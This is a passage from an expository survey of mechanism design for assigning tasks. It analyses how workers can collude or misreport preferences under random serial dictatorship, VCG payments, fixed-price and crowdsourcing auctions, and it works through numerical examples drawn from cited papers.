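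Pápai's lemma therefore fails for lotteries. Its proof takes the task that a member gets through the joint lie and moves it to the top of that member's list, but a member who gets a lottery has no single task to move. A weaker form of Maskin monotonicity, which Basteck calls *probabilistic monotonicity*, still applies. It requires that an assignment not become less likely when each agent's task in it keeps its place or moves up in that agent's list. Random serial dictatorship is the only mechanism that satisfies this condition, treats equals equally and is ex post efficient. But unlike Maskin monotonicity, probabilistic monotonicity does not prevent agents 1 and 2 from colluding.

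### What fairness rules out

Bade shows that the problem extends beyond random serial dictatorship. She calls a mechanism group strategyproof if, whenever a joint lie changes the members' lotteries, at least one member's truthful lottery dominates the one it gets from the lie. With at least three agents and three tasks, no mechanism that gives identical lotteries to agents with identical lists is both group strategyproof in this sense and ex post efficient.

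For three agents, suppose that such a mechanism exists and that everyone truly ranks the tasks a, b, c. By equal treatment, each agent gets each task with a chance of 1/3. Now consider two lies:

- If only agent 1 lies, by reporting b, a, c, efficiency means that it never gets a. Agents 2 and 3 then each get a with a chance of 1/2.
- If only agent 2 lies, by reporting a, c, b, it still gets a with a chance of 1/3, because a is at the top of both its lists. Efficiency means that it never gets b, so agents 1 and 3 each get b with a chance of 1/2. Agent 1 therefore gets a or b with a chance of 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6.

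If both agents lie, strategyproofness determines the remaining probabilities. Agent 1 only swaps its top two tasks, so its chance of getting one of them must still be 5/6, compared with 2/3 when both are honest. Agent 2 only swaps its bottom two, so its chance of getting a must still be 1/2, compared with 1/3 when both are honest. Neither agent's lottery under honest reports dominates its new one, which contradicts group strategyproofness.

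Whether this coalition would form depends on how its members value the tasks. Agent 1 ends up with lottery $r$ from the earlier table, which never gives it task a. If it values the tasks at 10, 9 and 0, its expected value rises from 6.3 to 7.5. If it values them at 10, 1 and 0, its expected value falls from 3.7 to 0.8, and it would refuse to take part.

Zhang closes this gap by requiring more fairness and finding a coalition whose members all get dominating lotteries by misreporting. This violates the weak version, and the members gain whatever values they place on the tasks. The result for three agents and at least three tasks assumes ex post efficiency, equal treatment of equals and two conditions on first choices. Agents with the same first choice must have the same chance of getting it, and an agent who ranks a task first must have a better chance of getting it than any agent who has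 some chance of it but ranks another task first.

The proof needs only the three agents from the earlier example. Whether agents 1 and 2 report a, b, c or b, a, c, agent 3 can never get a, because one of the other agents would then want to swap with it. Agents 1 and 2 therefore each get a with a chance of 1/2 in both cases. When they are honest, only agent 3 ranks b first, so it must have the highest chance of b, which leaves agents 1 and 2 with less than 1/3 each. When they lie, all three rank b first, so each gets it with a chance of 1/3. Lying therefore raises their chance of b without changing their chance of a, as it did under random serial dictatorship.

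With four or more agents who must accept whatever they get, the thesis also requires that if all agents agree on which tasks are at the bottom of their lists and in what order, they have equal chances of each of those tasks. Zhang (2019), in *Efficient and fair assignment mechanisms are strongly group manipulable*, reaches the same conclusion using equal treatment of equals and two different conditions, equal total assignment and uniform-head fairness. Zhang's theorem holds whether or not there are enough tasks for everyone.

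Aziz requires less fairness but more efficiency. The mechanism must not depend on the names of agents or tasks, and its lotteries must be SD-efficient. He proves that no such mechanism is weakly group strategyproof, even with as many tasks as agents. The theorem covers the probabilistic serial rule but not random serial dictatorship, which is not SD-efficient.

In Aziz's example, agents 1 and 2 rank the tasks a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, c, a, d. Either pair can claim to rank them b, a, c, d. His conditions then determine what the liars get:

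| Liars | Chance of first choice | Chance of second choice | Chance of third choice | Chance of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The agents in a pair have identical lists, so neither can have more than a 1/2 chance of any task. Honesty therefore cannot give an agent a better chance of its top task than lying does. The agent gains by lying unless honesty gives it a lower chance of d than lying does, or exactly the lottery in the table. Someone has to do d, so the four agents cannot all have less than a 1/4 chance of it. If the agents in one pair have more than a 1/4 chance, that pair gains by lying. If all four agents have a 1/4 chance, they all need the lottery in the table. Agents 1 and 2 would then have a total chance of 1/2 of getting b, and agents 3 and 4 a total chance of 1, which is impossible because the total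 for all four agents cannot exceed 1.

A manager can still combine any two of fairness, efficiency and group strategyproofness. Letting workers choose tasks in a fixed order is efficient and group strategyproof. A lottery that gives every assignment an equal chance, whatever preferences workers report, is fair and group strategyproof. The probabilistic serial rule and random serial dictatorship are fair and efficient.

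Restricting the possible rankings helps only in special cases. In *When are efficient and fair assignment mechanisms group strategy-proof?*, Zhang (2020) finds that if there are just two tasks and agents cannot refuse them, the fairness conditions guarantee group strategyproofness instead of ruling it out. Zhang also finds that the impossibilities otherwise persist unless the possible rankings have a special tier structure. They persist even when people rank meeting times by how close they are to their own ideal hour.

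### Agreements worth betraying

The lie by agents 1 and 2 gives each of them a better lottery, but each would do better still by letting the other lie alone. This table shows their chances under random serial dictatorship while agent 3 reports honestly:

| Reports | Agent 1's chances of a, b, c | Agent 2's chances of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 |
| Both report b, a, c | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
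| Only agent 2 reports b, a, c | 5/6, 0, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

The two agents face a prisoner's dilemma. If agent 1 breaks the agreement, it gets its first choice with probability 5/6, and agent 2 gets a worse lottery than if neither had lied.

Hosseinzadeh Ranjbar and Feizi (2025), in *Credibility of group manipulation in random assignments*, call a mechanism *collusion-proof* if every agreement to misreport is either unprofitable to form or profitable to betray. They prove that a mechanism has this property if and only if it is strategyproof and non-bossy. Random serial dictatorship is therefore collusion-proof, so collusion-proofness is compatible with ex post efficiency and equal treatment. Pápai's lemma, which fails for lotteries under the usual definition of group strategyproofness, holds for them under this definition.

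Suppose two agents misreport together, and neither would gain by switching alone to a truthful report. By strategyproofness, switching cannot hurt the agent who switches, so that agent's lottery stays the same. By non-bossiness, its partner's lottery stays the same too. So if agent 1 switches, agent 2 keeps the lottery it had under the joint misreport, and can then switch without losing anything. Agent 2 therefore does at least as well when both are truthful as when both misreport, and by the same argument so does agent 1.

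The test still detects favours like Ruth's. Ruth loses nothing by helping Ines, so she gains nothing by breaking her promise, and the agreement holds without trust.

Checking for betrayal seems reasonable when the agents are strangers who submit sealed lists once. Berga, Moreno and Barberà (2016), in *Immunity to Credible Deviations from the Truth*, had already argued that only some agreements to misreport are credible, and on that basis proposed a property between individual and group strategyproofness. In a strategyproof mechanism, the threat of betrayal is credible because an agent who returns to the truth has no reason to change its list again.

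It is much less convincing for colleagues who take part in a new draw every week. They can punish anyone who breaks a promise, and they may keep their own promises to preserve a gain of 1/6 in the chance of avoiding the worst task. But they can punish a betrayal only if they notice it, which depends partly on the manager. In the example, every assignment that can follow agent 1's betrayal can also occur when both agents keep their promise, so if the manager announces only who does what, agent 2 can never be sure that agent 1 cheated. If the manager also announces the order, or has the agents choose in person, the betrayal is obvious whenever agent 1 goes first. Announcing the order shows everyone that the draw was honest, but it also helps a coalition police its members.

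### How much a coalition can gain

A yes-or-no definition treats a tiny gain in the same way as a huge one. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, instead measure the gain in the worst case. They consider agents who want as many tasks as possible, put a number on each task and add these numbers up. For a single agent, the *incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which lying can raise its total value. For coalitions of at most $c$ agents, they use two measures:

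- The *group incentive ratio* is the smallest $R$ such that no coalition can multiply the value of every member by more than $R$.
- The *strong group incentive ratio* is the smallest $R$ such that no coalition can multiply any member's value by more than $R$ without making another member worse off.

When coalitions can be of any size, a mechanism is weakly group strategyproof if its group incentive ratio is 1, and group strategyproof if its strong ratio is 1.

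Huang and colleagues calculate both ratios exactly for three mechanisms. The first is the *probabilistic serial* rule, extended so that agents keep eating until every cake is gone. The second is *round-robin*, in which agents take turns picking one task at a time. The third is the *maximum Nash welfare* rule, which divides the tasks into shares to maximize the product of the agents' total values. This gives the same shares as a market in which everyone has the same amount of pretend money.

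| Mechanism | Incentive ratio, one agent | Group incentive ratio | Strong group incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Nash welfare | 2 | 2 | $c + 1$ |
| Probabilistic serial | 2 | $c + 1$ | $c + 1$ |
| Round-robin | 2 | $c + 1$ | unlimited if $c \ge 2$ |

An agent who misreports alone can at most double its value under all three mechanisms, but they differ in how much a coalition can gain. Nine colleagues who collude under the probabilistic serial rule might each multiply their value by almost ten, while under maximum Nash welfare at least one of them can at most double it.

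Under maximum Nash welfare, a pair of agents can nearly double its value by misreporting together. In one example, ten agents share ten tasks. Agents 1 and 2 value every task at 1, while the others value the last eight tasks at 1 and the first two at 0. If everyone reports honestly, each agent can get one whole task. If agents 1 and 2 instead claim to value only the last eight tasks, all ten agents appear to have the same preferences, and the rule gives each of them 0.8 of a task from those eight. The first two tasks are unclaimed, and if agents 1 and 2 get one each, their values rise to 1.8. Each can make sure of getting one by reporting a tiny value for it. With more agents, the gain approaches a factor of 2. If agent 2 settles for its original value of 1, agent 1 can get 2.6.

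For round-robin, the unlimited ratio can come from one agent doing another a favour. Suppose agent 1 picks first and values two tasks equally, while agent 2 values one at 100 and the other at 1. If agent 1 takes the task agent 2 values at 1 instead of the other, it loses nothing and multiplies agent 2's value by 100. The ratio has no limit because agent 2's share under honest reporting can be worth arbitrarily little to it.

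Huang and colleagues consider the incentive to lie reasonably bounded when the ratio is as low as 2, since finding the best lie takes knowledge and computation that people rarely have. Typical gains are probably much smaller than the worst case. In the earlier three-agent example, the pair gains about 23 percent under the probabilistic serial rule if both value the tasks at 10, 9 and 0, while the worst case for a pair is a factor of 3. Still, a ratio that grows with coalition size is a concern for a manager whose staff are well organised.

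### Tasks that arrive over time

So far, the manager has known all the tasks in advance, but in many workplaces tasks arrive one by one and someone must take each immediately. Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, studies this problem in American foster care, where supervisors assign each child to a caseworker and federal guidelines call for equal caseloads.

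Many agencies use *Rotation*, in which the next case goes to the caseworker who has waited longest for one. Nobody can gain by lying, alone or with others, because it ignores preferences. It is also wasteful, because caseworkers differ in which ages, languages and locations suit them. Highsmith proves that, over a long enough period, Rotation almost certainly leaves them with cases they would like to exchange.

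Exactly equal caseloads and efficiency can conflict even if everyone is honest. Suppose two agents must each take one of two tasks. From best to worst, agent 1 ranks the task types x, y, z, and agent 2 ranks them z, y, x. A task of type y arrives first. If agent 1 gets it and an x arrives next, agent 2 has to take the x, and the two would rather swap. If agent 2 gets the y and a z arrives next, agent 1 has to take the z, and they would again rather swap. Highsmith proves that no mechanism guarantees both efficiency and equal shares, up to the size of one task, for every sequence of arrivals.

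Highsmith's alternative, the *Dynamic Pseudomarket Mechanism*, therefore balances the work on average. It has three steps:

1. At the start, every agent reports how much it values each type of task.
2. The mechanism simulates a market in which agents use pretend money to buy chances of getting future tasks. It reduces the budget of any agent who would end up with too many tasks, and raises the budget of any agent who would end up with too few, until prices clear the market and everyone expects the same amount of work.
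3. When a task arrives, the mechanism draws an agent according to the chances that the agents bought.

The resulting assignment is always efficient for the tasks that arrive, and the agents' average workloads become equal in the long run. After $T$ tasks have been divided among $n$ agents, the average deviation from an equal share is at most $\sqrt{T/n}$. The median American caseworker gets about 14 cases a quarter, so the bound for a quarter is just under four cases.

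This mechanism is not strategyproof, and Highsmith proves that no mechanism can be strategyproof, efficient and balanced in the long run, because efficiency and balance together determine who gets what. Suppose two agents share 50 site visits and 50 reports. Agent 1 values a visit as much as three reports, and agent 2 values it as much as two. If agent 2 had some visits and agent 1 had some reports, both would gain by trading two visits for five reports. An efficient assignment rules out such trades, and balance requires each agent to do 50 tasks, so agent 1 must get all the visits and agent 2 all the reports.

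Now suppose agent 2 claims to value a visit as much as four reports. By the same reasoning, it gets all the visits, which doubles its total value. The manager cannot discourage the lie by giving the agent with the visits fewer tasks, because the assignment would no longer be balanced.

Any two of the properties are compatible. Giving all the work to one agent is efficient and strategyproof, at least if agents value every task, and a version of Rotation that takes workload into account is balanced and strategyproof. The Dynamic Pseudomarket Mechanism is efficient and balanced but not strategyproof. In the example, it would have to price a visit at two to three times as much as a report and give agent 1 correspondingly more money. Because balance equalises only the amount of work, agent 2 would have as many tasks as agent 1 but would prefer agent 1's.

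Highsmith shows that if agents' tastes are varied enough and all tasks count equally, the probability that an agent can gain more than any given amount by lying shrinks to zero as the firm grows. This is because almost everyone already gets mostly their favourite kinds of task. If the manager weights tasks by difficulty, agents can try to get more of the lighter ones, and in simulations their gains sometimes remain large. The result for large firms covers only agents who lie alone, so a team that coordinates its reports could still gain.

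## Assignment with payments

In Highsmith's market the money is pretend, and agents can spend it only on chances of getting tasks. With real payments, agents compare combinations of a task and a sum of money. The usual assumption is that an agent who does a task at a cost of $c$ and receives $p$ makes a profit of $p - c$, while an agent with neither a task nor a payment makes zero. Agents report their costs instead of ranking the tasks.

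Suppose the manager has one task, which three agents could do at costs of 3, 5 and 9. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest reported cost, so agent 1 gets 5 and makes a profit of 2. This rule is strategyproof because an agent's own report affects whether it wins but not how much it receives if it wins. Agent 2 could win only by reporting less than 3, and would then receive 3 for work that costs it 5.

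If agent 2 reports 9 instead of 5, agent 1 receives 9 and its profit rises from 2 to 6. Agent 2 earns nothing either way, so the mechanism is not strongly group strategyproof. It is still weakly group strategyproof, because only the winner receives money. A coalition whose members all strictly gain could therefore have only one member, and strategyproofness rules that out.

Not every pair can collude like this. Graham and Marshall (1987) found that a ring of buyers in this kind of auction gains nothing unless it includes the two buyers with the highest valuations, who correspond here to the two agents with the lowest costs. Agents 1 and 3 cannot raise the payment, because agent 2's report of 5 still sets it. A manager can also limit the overpayment by refusing to pay more than, say, 7, but the task then stays undone if everyone's cost is higher.

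Pápai's lemma no longer helps when there are payments, because money creates ties. For example, an agent whose cost is 5 is indifferent between doing the task for 5 and doing nothing. Hagen (2023) points out in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* that, with payments, group strategyproof mechanisms can be bossy, and strategyproof and non-bossy mechanisms can be vulnerable to joint misreporting.

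### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

The rule for one task is a special case of the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) rule, which works for any number of tasks. The manager chooses the assignment with the lowest total reported cost, $C$. Let $C_{-i}$ be the lowest total cost of getting everything done without agent $i$, and let $c_i$ be the cost that agent $i$ reports for the tasks it gets. The manager pays it

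$$p_i = C_{-i} - (C - c_i).$$

Agent 1 in the example is paid 5 − (3 − 3) = 5. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* traces the idea to a 1961 paper by William Vickrey, who showed that with such payments no agent can do better than report truthfully, whatever the others report. An agent's profit is $C_{-i}$, which it cannot influence, minus the total cost of the chosen assignment, counting its own cost at its true value. If the agent reports truthfully, the manager minimises that total.

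With several tasks, two agents can both gain by lying. Suppose a firm can do two tasks together for 10, and agents 1 and 2 can do one each for 8. The firm should get both tasks, since the two agents would cost 16. The table shows what happens when the agents lie:

| Reports of agents 1 and 2 | Who does the tasks | Payments | Profits of agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | The firm | 16 to the firm | 0 and 0 |
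| 0 and 8 | Agents 1 and 2 | 2 and 10 | −6 and 2 |
| 0 and 0 | Agents 1 and 2 | 10 and 10 | 2 and 2 |

If both report 0, each receives 10, because the manager would have to hire the firm if either were absent. Both gain strictly, so even weak group strategyproofness fails. The manager pays 20 instead of 16, and the true cost of the work rises from 10 to 16.

Neither agent can gain by breaking this agreement. If agent 1 goes back to reporting 8, it still receives 10, while agent 2 gets only 2 and loses 6. Each agent must therefore trust the other not to break the agreement out of carelessness or spite.

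Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Revenue Failures and Collusion in Combinatorial Auctions and Exchanges with VCG Payments*, examine when colluders can make the VCG outcome much worse, including in auctions where the bidders sell their services. According to *Leveraging Collusion In Combinatorial Auctions*, VCG has no useful guarantee of efficiency or revenue even with only two goods and two colluders who have moderate knowledge of the other bidders' valuations.

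If the coalitions are fixed in advance, the manager can ask agents to declare them. Hagen mentions several papers that make VCG resistant to collusion in this way. Treating agents 1 and 2 as one agent in the last example removes their incentive to lie, because if they lied, they would together receive 10 for work that costs them 16. In the example with one task, agents 1 and 2 would receive 9 as a team without lying. The manager then gets an efficient assignment but no longer benefits from competition between them.

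### One task per agent

The weak version survives if each agent takes at most one task. Suppose two clients would each pay up to 20 for their task, and the agents' costs are as follows:

| Agent | Cost of task a | Cost of task b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 |

Wages are *competitive* if every agent can have what it likes best at those wages, no two agents want the same task, and no client could do better by hiring someone else. Wages of 3 for a and 4 for b are competitive, with agent 1 doing a and agent 2 doing b. Wages of 9 for a and 10 for b are also competitive. At these higher wages, agent 1 makes a profit of 6 from a and would make 4 from b, and agent 2 makes 6 from b and would make 4 from a. Agent 3 cannot make a profit, but would if either wage were any higher.

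Demange and Gale (1985), in *The Strategy Structure of Two-Sided Matching Markets*, prove that there is always a competitive outcome that every agent likes at least as much as any other competitive outcome. It has the lowest competitive prices if the agents are buyers, and the highest competitive wages if they are workers. Demange and Gale also prove that if the manager always picks this outcome, no coalition of agents can make all its members better off by lying.

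*Endogenous shareholding auctions* (2026) states that VCG gives the same prices when each bidder wants one item and values money in the simple way assumed here. In the example, the cheapest assignment without agent 1 has agent 2 doing b and agent 3 doing a, at a total cost of 13. Subtracting agent 2's cost of 4 gives agent 1's wage of 9.

The proof follows the one for deferred acceptance, but uses a deal instead of a complaint. Demange and Gale show that if another outcome makes some agents better off than the best competitive outcome does, then an agent who does not gain and the client whose task goes to an agent who does could make a deal that both prefer. As before, the agent who does not gain must have lied, so not every liar can gain.

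If there are as many agents as tasks, it is easy to see why the agents cannot all gain by misreporting together. At the highest competitive wages, at least one client makes no profit, since otherwise all the wages could rise a little. Any outcome that made every agent better off would leave that client with a loss.

The theorem holds as long as agents always prefer more money and a large enough payment makes up for any task, even if an agent's profit is not its payment minus a fixed cost. It also holds if the manager responds to the false reports with a competitive outcome other than the best one for the agents.

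The limit of one task per agent prevents the collusion in the example with the firm. There, agents 1 and 2 could replace the firm only together, so each one's low report helped the other. When everyone takes at most one task, the agents only compete with one another. Demange and Gale show that adding an agent never makes the existing agents better off.

Strong group strategyproofness still fails. If agent 3 claims that each task would cost it 15, both wages rise to 15 and agent 3 loses nothing. Clients can also collude to push the wages down almost to 3 and 4 by claiming they would pay barely more than that. Demange and Gale prove that the clients can always force the competitive outcome that is best for them, and that no group of clients can then all gain by departing from their joint misreport.

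### Fair pay for positions

A manager filling positions within one organisation may care more about avoiding envy than about market prices. Suppose there are as many agents as positions and each position carries a sum of money. An assignment is *fair* in this literature if no agent would rather have another's position and pay. The manager sets a maximum payment for each position, then chooses the fair payments with the highest total within these limits.

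For example, suppose position a costs 2 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2, position b costs 6 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2, and neither position may pay more than 10. Position b then pays 10. Agent 2 takes b and makes 5, so a can pay at most 8 without making agent 2 envious. Agent 1 takes a and makes 6.

Andersson (2009), in *A general strategy-proof fair allocation mechanism revisited*, proves that this mechanism is weakly group strategyproof. Suppose a joint lie makes every liar better off, and consider the positions whose pay rises:

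- Every liar must end up in one of these positions. The other positions pay no more than before, and under honest reports the liar already liked its own position at least as much as any of them.
- The agents who held these positions under honest reports must hold them after the lie, perhaps in a different order. An honest agent who left one would envy whoever got it.
- Everyone else is therefore honest, and does not envy these positions even at the higher pay.

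The manager could therefore have raised the pay of these positions slightly under the honest reports, rearranging the agents who hold them if necessary, without making anyone envious or exceeding the maximums. This is a contradiction, because the honest payments already had the highest possible total.

Svensson (2009), in *Coalitional strategy-proofness and fairness*, shows that under a regularity condition, any fair mechanism in which no group can misreport to the benefit of all its members must pay out as much as possible subject to some upper limits. A manager who wants fair wages that are safe from such misreporting can therefore choose the limits, but cannot then pay less than they allow.

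An agent can still misreport to help another at no loss to itself. If agent 2 claims that b costs it 4 instead of 5, the payment for a can rise to 9 without making agent 2 envious. Agent 1 gains 1, and agent 2 still receives 10 for b.

### Fixed payments and the strong version

To prevent such favours, the manager must make payments much less flexible. Hagen shows that under a group strategyproof mechanism, a joint lie that doesn't change the members' tasks can't change their payments. The auction with costs of 3, 5 and 9 violates this condition because agent 2's lie changes what agent 1 receives for the same task.

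This rigidity conflicts with efficiency. Suppose the manager always gives a single task to the cheapest agent, and only agents 1 and 2 are cheap enough to matter. Agent 1 must then receive some fixed amount $t$ whenever it does the task, and some fixed amount $s$ whenever agent 2 does. Let agent 1's cost be $c$:

- If agent 2's cost is higher, agent 1 does the task but could avoid it by claiming a higher cost. Honesty requires $t - c \ge s$.
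- If agent 2's cost is lower, agent 2 does the task but agent 1 could get it by claiming a lower cost. Honesty requires $s \ge t - c$.

Both conditions must hold, so $c = t - s$. But $t$ and $s$ are fixed, while agent 1's cost $c$ could take many values, so no efficient mechanism is group strategyproof. Hagen proves this for any fixed number of identical units of work. Hagen also shows that if agents may refuse to take part, no work gets done when everyone's costs are high enough.

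A manager who doesn't need a fixed amount of work has more options. Hagen describes mechanisms in which the price per unit depends on how many agents are willing to work. With three agents, the manager might announce a price of 8 if all three take part, 6 if two do and 4 if only one does. Suppose the first unit costs the agents 3, 5 and 9. Agent 3 refuses to work for 8, so the price drops to 6, and agents 1 and 2 each supply as many units as they like at that price.

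Agent 3 could keep the price at 8 by pretending to be willing, but would then have to supply a unit at a loss of 1. In general, the price rises only if someone who would have dropped out stays in and loses money. Hagen proves that every group strategyproof mechanism that pays everyone the same price per unit and does not depend on the agents' names is equivalent to one of this kind. However, if the agents' costs are independent draws from the same distribution, a manager who values every unit equally gains nothing from the extra prices and can do just as well with one.

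Treating equal agents equally is harder when there is only one task. Offering it to one particular agent at a fixed price is group strategyproof, but the other agents can never get the task. In *Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions*, Hagen (2019) shows that if costs can be any amount in an interval, only trivial mechanisms resist coalitions and give agents with equal costs equal profits. In these mechanisms, everyone makes the same profit whatever the reports.

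If costs must be whole numbers and the lowest possible cost is 3, the manager can prevent joint misreporting. The manager has the task done only if someone reports 3, pays that agent 3.50 and gives everyone else 0.50. Anyone whose cost is 4 or more would lose money by claiming a cost of 3. But if the costs are 4, 5 and 9, the task stays undone, so this mechanism is hardly practical.

### Agents who can pay one another

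All the results so far assume that agents cannot pay one another. In the first auction, agent 1 gains 4 from agent 2's lie, so it could pay agent 2 for its help. Demange and Gale mention this weakness of their theorem. Side payments also defeat the mechanism with prices of 8, 6 and 4. If agent 3 stays in, agents 1 and 2 each gain at least 2, so either could cover agent 3's loss of 1.

In *Manipulation through Bribes*, Schummer (2000) calls a mechanism *bribe-proof* if it is strategyproof and no two agents can both gain by one paying the other to misreport. The briber still reports truthfully, so the condition rules out only the simplest kind of paid collusion. Even so, almost no mechanism with finitely many possible assignments satisfies it.

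Schummer first shows that no agent's report can affect another's profit. Suppose agent 2's cost rises gradually from 5 to 9. Under a strategyproof mechanism, the result for agent 2 can change only where agent 2 is indifferent between the old result and the new one. At that point, agent 2 could report a slightly different cost without losing anything. If the change affected agent 1's profit, agent 1 could pay agent 2 a small amount to make the report that gives agent 1 the higher profit. Agent 1's profit must therefore be the same on both sides of every such point, and so at every cost from 5 to 9.

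Since nobody else's report affects an agent's profit, each agent must always get its favourite among all the results the mechanism can produce. This is possible only if the agents' wishes never conflict. In one of Schummer's examples, two neighbours each have an air conditioner, and noise from the first neighbour's machine does 1 unit of harm to the second. The first may switch it on by paying the second 1, which exactly offsets the harm, so the second does not care whether it is on. Each neighbour controls its own machine at a fixed price, and neither has a reason to bribe the other.

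Scarce tasks do not allow such freedom, because two agents may want the same one. Schummer (2000), in *Eliciting Preferences to Assign Positions and Compensation*, finds that when agents receive positions along with money, essentially only constant mechanisms, in which the manager ignores the reports, resist bribes. Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, reaches this general conclusion under weaker assumptions about possible preferences.

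Even a fixed price for a single task fails to prevent joint misreporting if more than one agent can get the task. Suppose the manager offers a payment of 6 to agent 2, whose cost is 5, and then to agent 1, whose cost is 3, if agent 2 declines. Agent 1 can pay agent 2 an amount between 1 and 3 to decline, and both gain. The manager can prevent this only by making the offer to one agent and leaving the task undone if that agent declines.

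When the manager will buy any number of identical units, the agents' wishes do not conflict, and fixed prices work better. Hagen considers groups that can exchange money and units of work after the manager assigns the work, and calls a mechanism reallocation-proof if no such group can gain. This is stronger than Pápai's condition of the same name, which does not involve money. Hagen proves that a mechanism meets the stronger condition if and only if the manager offers everyone the same fixed price per unit and lets each agent supply as much as it likes, possibly plus a fixed lump sum.

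The proof starts from Schummer's result, which implies that each agent faces prices that the others cannot influence. It must then show that these prices are equal. Suppose the manager would pay 7 for another unit from agent 1 but only 5 for one from agent 2, who could produce it at a cost of 6. Agent 1 can sell the unit to the manager for 7 and pay 6.50 to agent 2 for producing it, so each gains 0.50. All such opportunities disappear only if everyone faces the same price.

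Under a constant mechanism, agents could gain by trading units if one can produce them more cheaply than another. Hagen remarks that a manager might reasonably tolerate this, because it makes production cheaper and costs the manager nothing.

In *Matching Tasks to Agents*, Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026) study a manager who pays for a task only if it succeeds and cannot observe the agents' costs, chances of success or effort. If the manager picks one agent and one payment in advance, the expected profit is at least $1/(NK)$ of what a manager who knew the costs and chances would make, with $N$ agents and $K$ possible types of each. With ten agents of five types, that guarantee is 2 percent. The paper does not consider collusion, but this offer leaves nobody to bribe because only one agent's report matters. The paper also shows that no mechanism does much better in the worst case,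 so the low guarantee is mostly due to not knowing the agents' costs.

### Bribes between strangers

Schummer's result assumes that the briber knows the other agent's cost. Suppose agent 1 does not know agent 2's cost, and offers agent 2 money to report 9 if that cost is 5. If the cost is really 9, agent 2 can claim that it is 5, take the money and report 9, as it would have done without the bribe.

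Schummer discusses a 1996 paper by Jacques Crémer, who let agents collude only through schemes that give them no reason to lie to each other. For choices between two outcomes, Crémer found VCG mechanisms that no pair can exploit this way. Groups of three can always exploit them, although two of the three could then cheat the third.

Uncertainty protects less in auctions. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* concludes that when bidders know only their own valuations, no efficient and strategyproof mechanism resists even very simple bribes.

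A manager can do better by no longer requiring that honesty be best whatever the others report. In *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation*, Safronov modifies VCG so that each pair of agents compensate each other directly for the effects of their reports. Under certain conditions, this guarantees every honest agent the profit it could expect before anyone reported, whatever the others do. A group that lies therefore bears the whole effect of its lie on total profit, and it cannot gain because the honest assignment is efficient.

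### Crowdsourcing auctions

Online platforms that recruit many people for small jobs often use auctions in which the lowest bidders win. Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Collusion-Resistant Worker Recruitment in Crowdsourcing Systems*, give an example with four agents whose costs are 15, 17, 20 and 60. The platform needs two of them and pays each winner the lowest losing bid, which is 20. If the third agent bids 59 instead of 20, the winners receive 59 each, and the second agent can share its extra 39 with the third.

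Xiao and colleagues simulated an auction with 5,000 agents of ten types, such as different age groups or regions. A single colluding pair hardly affected the platform's total payment, but 1,000 pairs raised it fivefold. They argue that small groups are the main danger, since studies of other auctions have found that most colluding groups have fewer than six members, and friends can easily form a small group online.

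Earlier impossibility results imply that, without further assumptions, no mechanism can fully resist agents who share their profits and still come close to minimising the payment or achieving any other worthwhile goal. Xiao and colleagues therefore aim for a mechanism in which, with some probability $p$, no coalition up to a chosen size $t$ can raise its members' total profit by coordinating their bids. Agents with better reputations count for more towards this size. The platform chooses from a fixed list of prices and uses random rounding, so a few false bids usually do not change the price.

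On data from the freelancing platform Guru, the scheme cost 4.9 times the optimal payment in an ideal case without collusion, compared with up to 20.1 times for a baseline scheme without these protections. Even 4.9 times is a lot to pay for a platform with little risk of collusion. The scheme also guarantees only with probability $p$ that honesty is best for a single agent and that no agent works at a loss, whereas the ordinary auction always guarantees both.

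The definition also measures the gain of one coalition at a time, with all other agents bidding honestly, but the fivefold increase came from a thousand pairs colluding at once.

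## Collusion the definition leaves out

Group strategyproofness assumes that agents keep the tasks they receive and that a coalition knows the exact outcome of its lie. In practice, agents can swap tasks afterwards, and they often have to agree on a lie before they know what their colleagues want. They may also overlook a lie that would benefit them, but a mechanism that allows such a lie still fails the definition.

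### Misreporting and then swapping

Suppose three agents choose in the order 1, 2, 3. Agent 1 ranks the tasks a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a. If all are honest, they get a, b and c respectively. If agent 1 instead takes b, agent 2 takes c and agent 3 gets a. Agents 1 and 3 then swap. Agent 1 still has its first choice, agent 3 has moved up from its second choice to its first, and agent 2 has dropped from its first to its second.

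Choosing in turn is group strategyproof, so the lie would be pointless without the swap. Pápai's *reallocation-proofness*, from her 2000 paper, deals with such schemes. Let $R'$ be the profile after agents $i$ and $j$ change their lists. A mechanism is reallocation-proof if there are no $R$, $i$, $j$ and false lists that satisfy all of these conditions:

$$f_j(R') \; R_i \; f_i(R), \qquad f_i(R') \; P_j \; f_j(R),$$
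$$f_h(R'_h, R_{-h}) = f_h(R) \neq f_h(R') \ \text{ for } h = i, j.$$

The first line means that after the swap, $i$ is no worse off and $j$ is better off. The second means that an agent who lies alone gets the same task as it would by being honest, but the joint lie changes both agents' tasks. Fujinaka and Wakayama (2024), in *Reallocation-proofness in object reallocation problems with single-dipped preferences*, explain that such collusion is *self-enforcing* because neither agent loses by lying if its partner reports honestly after all.

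The scheme above fails this extra condition because agent 1 gets b instead of a when it lies alone, so Pápai's definition doesn't count it as collusion. Yet agent 1 risks little, because both of its colleagues rank b first and whichever of them ends up with a will trade it for b.

The extra condition is needed because no efficient mechanism could pass the test without it, even with only three agents and three tasks. There are three profiles in which one agent ranks the tasks a, b, c and the other two rank them b, c, a. In each, efficiency gives a to the agent who ranks it first, and one of the others gets b.

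- When agent 1 is the one who wants a, suppose agent 2 wins b. (The numbering doesn't matter.)
- When agent 3 is the one who wants a, agent 2 must win b again. If agent 1 won it, agents 1 and 3 could submit each other's lists at the first profile and then swap tasks, as in the example.
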